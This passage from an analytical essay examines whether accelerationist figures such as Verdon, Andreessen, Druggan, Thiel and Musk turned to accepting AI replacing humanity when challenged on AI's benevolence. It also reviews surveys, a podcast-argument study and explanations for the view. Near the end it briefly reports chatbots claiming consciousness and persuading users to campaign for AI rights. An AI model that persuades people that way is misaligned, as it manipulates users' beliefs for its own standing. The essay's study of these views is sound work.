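In March 2023 Verdon and bayeslord held a live audio discussion with the investor Marc Andreessen, which a listener wrote up as *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. Andreessen called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". He argued that the main problem since the 1970s had been too little change, and that slow growth had deprived people of great gains in welfare and made politics a fight over scarce resources. When he asked whether this was e/acc, Verdon replied, "Nailed it."

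Andreessen's definition is entirely about human prosperity, but the founding text, published eight months earlier, had called Verdon a post-humanist. The post-human view therefore came before the reassuring definition. Someone who first encountered e/acc in this conversation, and later heard Verdon say he was at peace with every path, could easily but wrongly conclude that he had retreated under pressure.

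A doubt about human welfare came up, but nobody pressed it. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, was explaining Nick Land's idea that capitalism is building an alien intelligence, perhaps not for humanity's benefit. He wondered whether it was people's place to direct it. Andreessen said that in Land's view humans are something like its slaves. Masad contrasted this with e/acc, which sees capitalism as something that keeps giving, and Andreessen agreed, saying, "It's actually good."

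He was thus aware of the successionist conclusion but preferred the reassuring one. However, the conversation was friendly, and nobody asked him to defend that preference.

Andreessen gave a fuller answer in an essay that June, "Why AI Will Save the World". He argued that AI is not alive, has not evolved to fight for survival and has no wants of its own, so it will not decide to kill anyone. Verdon has said something similar about present-day models. But a chess program has no wants in the ordinary sense either, and it still captures its opponent's pieces. An AI without wants could likewise harm us if it acted effectively towards a goal that conflicts with ours. Andreessen's argument also differs from the benevolence claim, because an AI that wanted nothing would not want to be kind.

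In October 2023 Andreessen published a manifesto that compared slowing AI down to murder, arguing that AI could prevent deaths. 404 Media's *marc andreesen manifesto says ai regulation is a form of murder* placed him at the extreme end of e/acc, among people who see rapid development as the only way to save humanity. The comparison makes sense only if human deaths are very bad, so it would be a strange basis for later claiming that the end of humanity is acceptable. In these three statements Andreessen makes no such claim and maintains that AI will be good for people.

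Bayeslord is harder to classify. Bayeslord co-wrote the founding text, but it names only Verdon as an example of a post-humanist. In the March discussion, bayeslord's main fear was government control. Bostrom had written a paper about extreme surveillance as a possible remedy for very dangerous technologies, and bayeslord thought something like it was becoming plausible. Bayeslord's answer was to spread AI so widely that everyone's capabilities rose together and no one could exploit a large advantage.

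Later, Masad complained that e/acc had no catchy reply to the idea that AI will kill everyone. bayeslord agreed that there was "a huge gaping hole", and suggested that ordinary people would get used to ChatGPT and grow attached to its comforts. That may be a good forecast of public opinion, but people also grow attached to things that harm them, so it has no bearing on whether the fear is justified.

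The two founders debated AI safety that month with Nathan Labenz, another podcaster. In the notes to Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), a section on transhumanism is followed by one titled "Equanimity amidst the singularity". This title is slight evidence that the calm Verdon expressed to Hsu in 2026 was already part of e/acc's message nine months before Yudkowsky's challenge.

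### Druggan and Thiel in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Michael Druggan, who worked at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, wrote on X that he would regard a true superintelligence as a worthy successor to humanity. He did not want it to be aligned with his interests. He hoped it would like him and give him a good future, but said he would accept his fate if it found a better use for his atoms. He soon left the company, and Musk attributed his departure to philosophical disagreements.

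Druggan expressed the hope and the acceptance together, and he did not present the hope as a reason for building AI. Unless he had earlier promised that AI would be good for people, successionism was his starting position rather than a fallback. He also set a very low standard for a worthy successor. He seems to have required only that it be superintelligent, while Faggella and Alexander also ask for consciousness.

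Advocates may learn from his departure that saying such things under their own names is risky, even at a company that is building AI as fast as it can. If so, the public record will contain more reassurance and less successionism than people express in private.

The investor Peter Thiel became an example of successionism mostly because he hesitated when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him this in June 2025, and Thiel paused for so long that Douthat remarked on it. When Douthat asked again whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes, then added that he also wanted to solve humanity's problems radically. He then talked about transhumanism and his wish to transform the human body much more completely than medicine now allows.

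Thiel's pause alarmed many people, and whether the human race should endure is a strange question to hesitate over. But a transhumanist who wants people to become immortal, with altered bodies, may honestly not know whether that counts as "the human race" enduring. Thiel did not say that new machines should take over, and he eventually answered that humanity should survive. He was also not retreating from an earlier confidence in AI's benevolence. He had not promised that a superintelligence would be kind, and in the same interview he guessed that AI would matter about as much as the internet had.

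### Musk's path from fear

Musk did not move in the direction a fallback requires. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but that it was increasingly probable they were. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In 2015 he took humanity's side against Page. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he founded xAI that year.

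Musk was still using the bootloader phrase in October 2026. The image fits a successionist's view of history, since it makes humans a step towards something greater. But it doesn't settle whether the possible future it describes would be good, so people can use it in despair or in celebration. Musk first used it to express a fear.

Elon Musk came closest to shifting his position in July 2025, when xAI launched Grok 4. He said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

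But Musk was talking about making his peace with an outcome he still called bad. Someone can find something to be glad of in a bad outcome without thinking it ought to happen. The case would meet the rule if he had said that humanity's replacement would be no great loss.

Musk's actions changed most over these years. In 2014 he was warning about AI, and by 2026 he was building it on a vast scale. Verdon told Manifold that Musk's plans for satellites that run AI on solar energy were "straight up e/acc gospel". Musk kept much of his original fear but changed his practical conclusion, which is the reverse of a fallback. He may have decided that others would build superintelligence anyway and that he would rather be among them. That is an argument from inevitability and does not depend on successionism.

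### The cases side by side

The young Yudkowsky belongs with these speakers too. When he lost his early confidence that intelligence leads to goodness, he stopped wanting to build AI fast, as we would expect if his reason for building it had been that it would be benevolent.

None of the nine people in the table meets the rule for a shift. Page comes close only if we rely on Musk's testimony and set aside Tegmark's earlier account.

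These nine advocates are a small, unrepresentative set. They are included because they said something memorable in public, often to a hostile or famous questioner, and critics have preserved the most shocking remarks. A researcher who changed her mind privately would not appear. Even nine advocates chosen at random would be too few to estimate reliably how common such shifts are. If a fifth of all advocates had shifted, a random sample of nine would still include none of them about 13% of the time.

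| Speaker | Date | First claim | Challenge | Reply | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 1997 | A superintelligence would be moral | It might wipe out humanity | Then that would be right, or nothing would be | Held both at once; later gave up both |
| Page | 2015 | Digital life is desirable and will almost certainly turn out well | Musk asked why it would not destroy everything people care about | Called Musk a speciesist; by Musk's account, said extinction would be fine if AI survived | Held both at once |
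| Sutton | 2023–25 | AI will succeed humans, who may enjoy a comfortable retirement | A journalist asked about AI deciding to wipe out humanity | It would be OK if humans were holding the universe back | Successionism first |
| Verdon | 2022–26 | Intelligence should move beyond the human form | Yudkowsky's test; Leahy; Hsu's point that nothing could compensate for losing humans | No known answer to the test; growth is not his only value; at peace with every path, but hopes for symbiosis | Successionism first, then some movement towards reassurance |
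| bayeslord | 2022–23 | No particular allegiance to biology, in a text written with Verdon | The fear that AI will kill everyone | People will grow attached to AI, and central control is the greater danger | Unclear |
| Andreessen | 2023 | Faster technological progress raises human welfare | Land's view that capitalism may not serve humans; the fear that AI will kill people | Capitalism is good for people, and AI has no wants | Kept to the claim that AI is good for humans |
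| Druggan | 2025 | A true superintelligence would be a worthy successor | It might have a better use for his atoms | He would accept that | Successionism first |
| Thiel | 2025 | None about AI being kind | Douthat asked whether the human race should endure | Hesitated, then said yes, but wanted radical change | Unclear |
| Musk | 2014–26 | Humans may be only a bootloader for AI, which he feared | His own doubt, in 2025, that AI would be good | It probably will be, and he is somewhat reconciled if not | Unclear; began from fear |

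## How common the view is, and why people arrive at it

There are few figures on how many people accept AI succession, or on how many came to accept it after losing confidence that AI would be kind. Most are personal impressions or come from surveys on other topics. We can't estimate either number from nine well-known advocates.

### Insiders' estimates

Andrew Critch, the AI safety researcher who named successionism, thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay about causing human extinction to serve other goals. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he bases this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

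If he spoke to 300 people, his range would mean 3 to 30 of them. He didn't choose them at random, and people who like discussing the end of humanity may have sought him out because he has worked on the subject for over a decade. But developers are probably franker with a colleague than with a pollster, so he may have heard views that a survey would miss.

Critch also defines successionism differently. For him, a successionist foresees that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepts this for whatever reason, including selfishness. He compares some successionists to tobacco companies, which get rich by making other people ill. A developer who would risk everyone's life for money need not think that AI ought to replace us, and someone who would welcome AI successors in five hundred years doesn't meet Critch's definition. His figure could therefore overstate or understate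 how common it is to think that AI succession would be good.

Critch thinks a small minority could do great harm. He expects 1–10% of all humans to tolerate an economy that increasingly serves machines, in which mining and manufacturing flourish while farming and health care decline. These people would gain power from this until they too died and AI replaced them. This forecast doesn't measure what people think now, but it explains why Critch doesn't believe obedient AI would be enough to protect humanity, because some of the people it obeyed might not mind if humanity died out.

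The most specific figure for effective accelerationism comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in December 2023 that, according to surveys, perhaps 15% of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed the position he attributed to Verdon, that it would be fine if all humans died. The figure is hearsay unless the original surveys turn up, and they appear to be untraceable. Without them, nobody can tell how many people answered, how the pollster found them or exactly what they agreed to. If 6 people out of 40 said yes, random error alone would leave the true share anywhere between about 7% and 29%.

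Other writers give only impressions. *Alignment and Succession* says that successionists "still seem few in number" but are gaining influence among people close to AI development. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* calls the wish for posthuman beings to replace humanity "fairly widespread within Silicon Valley". Both could be right, because even if only 5% of developers were successionists, a random team of 50 would have a more than 90% chance of including at least one.

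### Surveys of researchers and the public

The largest surveys ask how likely extinction is, not whether it would be acceptable. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four ways, and the median answer was a 5% chance on three of the questions and 10% on the fourth. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%.

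One question asked researchers how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans, and gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. A successionist could agree that extinction would be extremely bad for humans but still think it good overall, and had no way to say so. So they could give the same answer as a researcher who dreads succession.

Rethink Priorities polled the American public online in April 2023 and based its estimates on the answers of 2,444 adults. It asked about pausing and regulating AI, the chance of extinction within 10 and 50 years, and whether AI would do more good or harm. It did not ask whether replacement by AI would be acceptable, though other pollsters may have.

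Even a direct question would need careful wording, because people might accept a peaceful succession by conscious AI in the distant future but reject a violent one next year. Careless answers also matter when few people hold the view. If 1% of the public accepted extinction and another 3% gave the same answer by mistake or as a joke, the poll would show 4%, and three-quarters of the apparent successionists would not hold the view.

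### What guests on Lex Fridman's podcast argued

Koçak and colleagues analysed long interviews instead of polling people. The first version of *Why They Disagree*, from December 2025, covered 463 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. A revised version from September 2026 covers 491 of the first 493 episodes and analyses 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects.

The researchers used language models for most of the reading. Two models separately summarised what each guest said about AI and broke the summary into arguments, and a third compared their work and chose or combined the results. Each argument has a conclusion and premises, and the models sorted the premises into claims about the present, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. They also added premises that an argument needed but the guest hadn't stated. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun concluded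 that stories of sudden doom are implausible. He stated the premise that intelligence does not in itself bring a desire to dominate, and the models added the premise that gradual progress leaves time to develop safety measures.

The models then labelled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral, and compared opposing arguments to find where their reasoning differed. Two doctoral students checked 200 arguments from 30 summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. However, models had also written the summaries, and the students checked the arguments only against these, so they would not have caught a summary that misrepresented the guest.

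One group of arguments concerns whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor. It contains 20 optimistic arguments and 16 pessimistic ones. AI outlasts or replaces humans in some arguments on each side, so these counts do not show how many favour a protector or a successor. The table lists the arguments that bear most directly on succession.

| Argument | Side | Lines of reasoning | Speakers |
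|---|---|---|---|
| AI will solve threats such as nuclear war and engineered diseases | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| AI can carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans die | Optimistic | 4 | 4 |
| A future of people, machines or hybrids is not inherently threatening | Optimistic | 3 | 3 |
| AI will make humans obsolete and become the successor species | Pessimistic | 7 | 6 |
| Machines will outlast fragile humans over cosmic time | Pessimistic | 2 | 2 |
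| Competition will favour AI until it displaces humans | Pessimistic | 2 | 1 |

The most common prediction of succession is therefore fairly pessimistic, and the six people who made it should not count as successionists for that alone. The four who spoke of AI carrying life into space come closer to successionism. So does a speaker elsewhere in the study who argued that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because the AI would probably have a higher purpose and interesting things could still happen in the universe. But even they may only have been looking for consolation in a disaster.

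Open successionism is probably rare on the podcast, since guests disagreed about existential risk mainly over causes and forecasts rather than moral values. But guests may hold the view more often than they express it. A guest with a company to promote has good reason not to volunteer the opinion that humanity's end would be acceptable, and may never be asked about it.

### Why these figures can't show a shift

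If 10% of AI developers accept succession, a single poll would give the same result whether they had all held that view since they were students or had all adopted it last year after losing faith in AI's kindness.

Two polls would not show whether developers turn to successionism when their belief in AI's benevolence is challenged. If the share of successionist developers rose from 5% to 10% over three years, some developers might have changed their minds, but companies might instead have hired people who were already successionists. To find a shift, researchers need the same person's view before and after that belief is challenged.

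The podcast could supply a little of this evidence. The first version of *Why They Disagree* had 463 transcripts but only 408 speakers, so some guests must have returned. A researcher could compare what they said on each visit, if Fridman asked about humanity's survival each time. *Why They Disagree* compares optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, not one person's earlier and later views.

### A study that could measure shifts

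A better study would interview the same people several times:

1. Researchers would recruit AI developers at random from staff lists, so as not to rely on volunteers, and promise them anonymity.
2. They would ask how likely a superintelligence is to treat humans well and why, how acceptable displacement and extinction would be, how fast companies should build AI, and what would change the person's mind about speed.
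3. A few weeks later, a randomly chosen half would read a strong case against the benevolence claim. The other half would read something equally long about an unrelated subject.
4. Everyone would answer the original questions again, immediately and after six months.

A developer who fell back on successionism would start by relying on the claim that AI will be benevolent and rejecting the replacement of humans by AI. After that claim was challenged, they would be less confident that AI will be kind, more willing to accept replacement, and just as keen on developing AI quickly. A second group that isn't challenged is needed for comparison, because people's answers vary from month to month anyway.

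Suppose 400 developers start out in this position and 200 of them read the challenge. If 24 of those 200 later show the whole pattern, compared with 8 of the other 200, the challenge produced it in about 8% of its readers. Allowing for chance, the true figure would probably be between about 3% and 13%.

The first interview could affect the results by giving people an idea they hadn't considered or making them reluctant to contradict an earlier answer. To check this, the researchers could skip that interview for some randomly chosen participants and see whether their later answers differed from everyone else's.

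A harder problem is that some people will hide a view that could damage their careers. A list experiment protects them by asking only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones. Half of the respondents get three harmless statements, and the rest get the same three plus one accepting human extinction. If the averages are 1.60 and 1.67, about 7% probably agree with the extra statement. Because individual answers stay hidden, the method can't reveal which respondents changed their minds. It also needs very large samples, because a small difference between the averages could easily be due to chance.

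Successionists and their critics could design the study together and agree in advance on what would count as a shift, which would make it harder for either side to dismiss an unwelcome result. Koçak and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Josh Rosenberg and others that used this approach, known as adversarial collaboration, to examine how people update their beliefs in debates about AI risk.

Reading a text is also much milder than seeing an AI system do something frightening at work. Researchers could follow developers for years and interview them after such events. They would lose random assignment but learn more about how people react when the danger seems real.

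### Four explanations and what they predict

People who accept succession may do so because it relieves their distress about AI, because their ethics implies it, because it is convenient, or because they wanted it all along. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Who should accept succession most often | When they should adopt it | What should make them give it up |
|---|---|---|---|
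| Relief from distress | People who build AI and fear it | As the danger comes to seem closer | Another source of relief, such as a different job |
| Welfare-maximising ethics | People who add up welfare in other matters too | When they conclude that AIs could have better lives than humans | Evidence that AI can't feel anything |
| Convenience | People who gain money or influence from fast development | When critics or regulators threaten to slow it | A change in what benefits them |
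| The aim all along | People with long-standing posthumanist beliefs | Before anyone challenges them | No argument about AI's kindness |

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit starts his explanation with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, and almost all of them want to think of themselves as good. They may also feel sad that AI will make human achievements matter less, or fear being on the wrong side of history. Successionism eases all of this by casting the builder as a hero and the future as good.

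A smoker who knows that smoking kills is in a similar position. He can quit, doubt the evidence, or decide that a long life is overrated. Successionism resembles the last choice, because it leaves the danger unchanged but makes the loss seem smaller. Kulveit says most people in AI find relief in other ways, such as by telling themselves that the risk isn't very high or that good people had better build AI first.

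Kulveit's explanation is the only one of the four in which doubts about AI's kindness would push people towards successionism. It therefore best accounts for successionism as a fallback, though convenience could also lead people there. Of the nine advocates, Musk in 2025 comes closest to fitting this explanation, though he called the outcome he feared bad. Kulveit also expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development, which is consistent with Critch's impression that many of his colleagues are successionists. However, people with posthumanist beliefs may be more likely to go into AI, which would produce the same result.

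One commenter objected that most successionists never feel the fear or sadness Kulveit describes, because they assume progress is good and don't seriously consider the downsides. An interviewer could test this by asking developers how they felt about AI before they accepted succession. If most were cheerful throughout, Kulveit would be wrong about them.

He also names AI itself as a newer influence. Chatbots that claim to be conscious or form bonds with users may spread the idea that AI deserves a share of the future, although companies train their models to be more restrained. Critch has met people whose romantic attachment to AI seemed to strengthen a bias against humanity. If this influence is important, successionism should be more common among people who spend many hours talking to chatbots, including those who have never worked on AI.

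**Welfare-maximising ethics.** Some people seem to reach successionism by argument. If welfare matters equally whoever has it, and AIs could have far more of it than humans, replacing humans with AIs can look like an improvement. *Discussion Thread*, which introduced a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, defined "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life and not only humans. Its reason was that futures with thriving digital minds, whose interests count morally, probably hold most of the expected value. This definition shows no sign of distress and doesn't imply that AI companies should hurry.

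People who reason this way should apply the same standard to animals, and should lose interest in an AI successor if it turned out to feel nothing. A developer who isn't troubled by factory farming but says we must let happier machines replace us probably has some other motive.

*Alignment and Succession* traces this reasoning to a belief in expanding moral concern, which it admires, combined with a habit of treating value as abstract. It imagines a "forest successionist" who asks what people like about forests and offers to replace the trees with plastic ones that have more of each quality. The list of qualities leaves out much of what makes a forest good. A commenter replied that plastic trees would obviously be worse, and described a forest that would be better, with trees as tall as redwoods, fruit, fireflies and no mosquitoes. The reply is fair, because the example shows only that some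 replacements are bad. But the commenter could judge the improved forest by imagining a walk in it, and a civilisation of unfamiliar minds is much harder to judge that way.

Some people accept succession without trying to maximise anything. Another commenter feels no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and expects neither to share his values. The commenter who described the better forest imagines people one day preferring a wise and compassionate AI to any children they might have. A survey that covered only utilitarian arguments would miss anyone who feels this way without adding up welfare.

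The belief that it is acceptable for AI to replace humanity is convenient for anyone who wants to build AI without delay. Critch's successionists include people who put their own or their group's goals ahead of humanity, and people focused on short-term goals, whom he compares to oil executives who ignore global warming. He adds that successionist developers can work together without saying which kind they are.

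Successionism is an inconvenient argument to make in public, though. A company that wants to avoid regulation would do much better to promise cures for cancer. The guests at Faggella's symposium wanted anonymity, and Druggan left xAI soon after he stated his view openly. If convenience were the main cause, we would expect developers to reassure the public and to express successionism only in private, if at all, where it might ease their consciences. The convenience explanation would then be hard to distinguish from Kulveit's.

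The podcast study is a very indirect test of whether people's interests shape what they say about AI. In its first version, industry executives were no more likely than academics to express optimism about AI risk. They were somewhat less likely to express pessimism, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. This is weak evidence that their interests shaped what they said, since a strong influence might have made them more optimistic as well. The opinions were about AI risk in general, so they may reveal little about who accepts succession.

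Torres argues that the dominant outlook in Silicon Valley has long been tied to replacing biological humanity, whether with new AIs or altered humans. On this account, people who voice successionism when challenged already wanted it and have only become more open about it. Sutton and Verdon fit this account well, since both welcomed a move beyond humans in their earliest clear statements. Andreessen does not fit it, because he kept insisting that AI would be good for people. Yudkowsky doesn't either, because he gave up his youthful willingness to accept extinction when he stopped believing that intelligence leads to goodness.

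Torres's account risks becoming impossible to disprove, because almost any record will fit if open approval of replacement supports it and silence means only that a person is too careful to express approval. But Torres also makes a testable prediction that people in this movement will increasingly argue in public about which kind of human extinction is best, not about whether extinction is good. If most of them argue instead for keeping biological humans alive, that would count against Torres's account.

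The explanations can overlap, since a developer may have found the utilitarian argument convincing partly because it was a relief. To help tell them apart, one could ask whether the developer would accept being replaced by an AI that feels nothing, or by one built by a rival company or a hostile government. Someone who cares only about total welfare should reject the unconscious AI and not mind who built a conscious one. If the developer approves only of their own company's successor, they are probably protecting their interests or their self-image.

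### Explaining a belief does not refute it

Successionism could comfort developers or make them rich and still be true. Similarly, a man may believe he locked his front door because thinking otherwise would keep him awake, and he may well have locked it. Kulveit says he is examining why such ideas spread, whether or not they are true, and he puts his arguments against them in an appendix.

Explaining why people hold a view can still weaken the evidence their agreement provides. If the man would believe the door was locked either way, his confidence gives his wife no evidence that it is, and she should go and check. Likewise, if developers would accept succession with or without good arguments for it, the number who accept it is no reason for anyone else to do so. Kulveit gives a similar warning about AI. He says that some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to campaign for AI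 rights, and that becoming more persuasive is different from making progress in moral philosophy. None of this affects Shiller's arguments for replacement, because readers can assess them without knowing why he believes them.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in a comment on Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, called it bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and said someone could write much the same essay about the AI safety movement. Kulveit replied that he has some of the same concerns about how beliefs in doom spread. He also thinks explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of what the ideology is. If he is right, such explanations can turn people against true beliefs as easily as false ones.

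Successionists can use the same method, as Verdon did when he told Hsu that natural selection makes people want humanity to survive. People with that wish can still ask whether it is a good one, just as successionists can ask about their own view.
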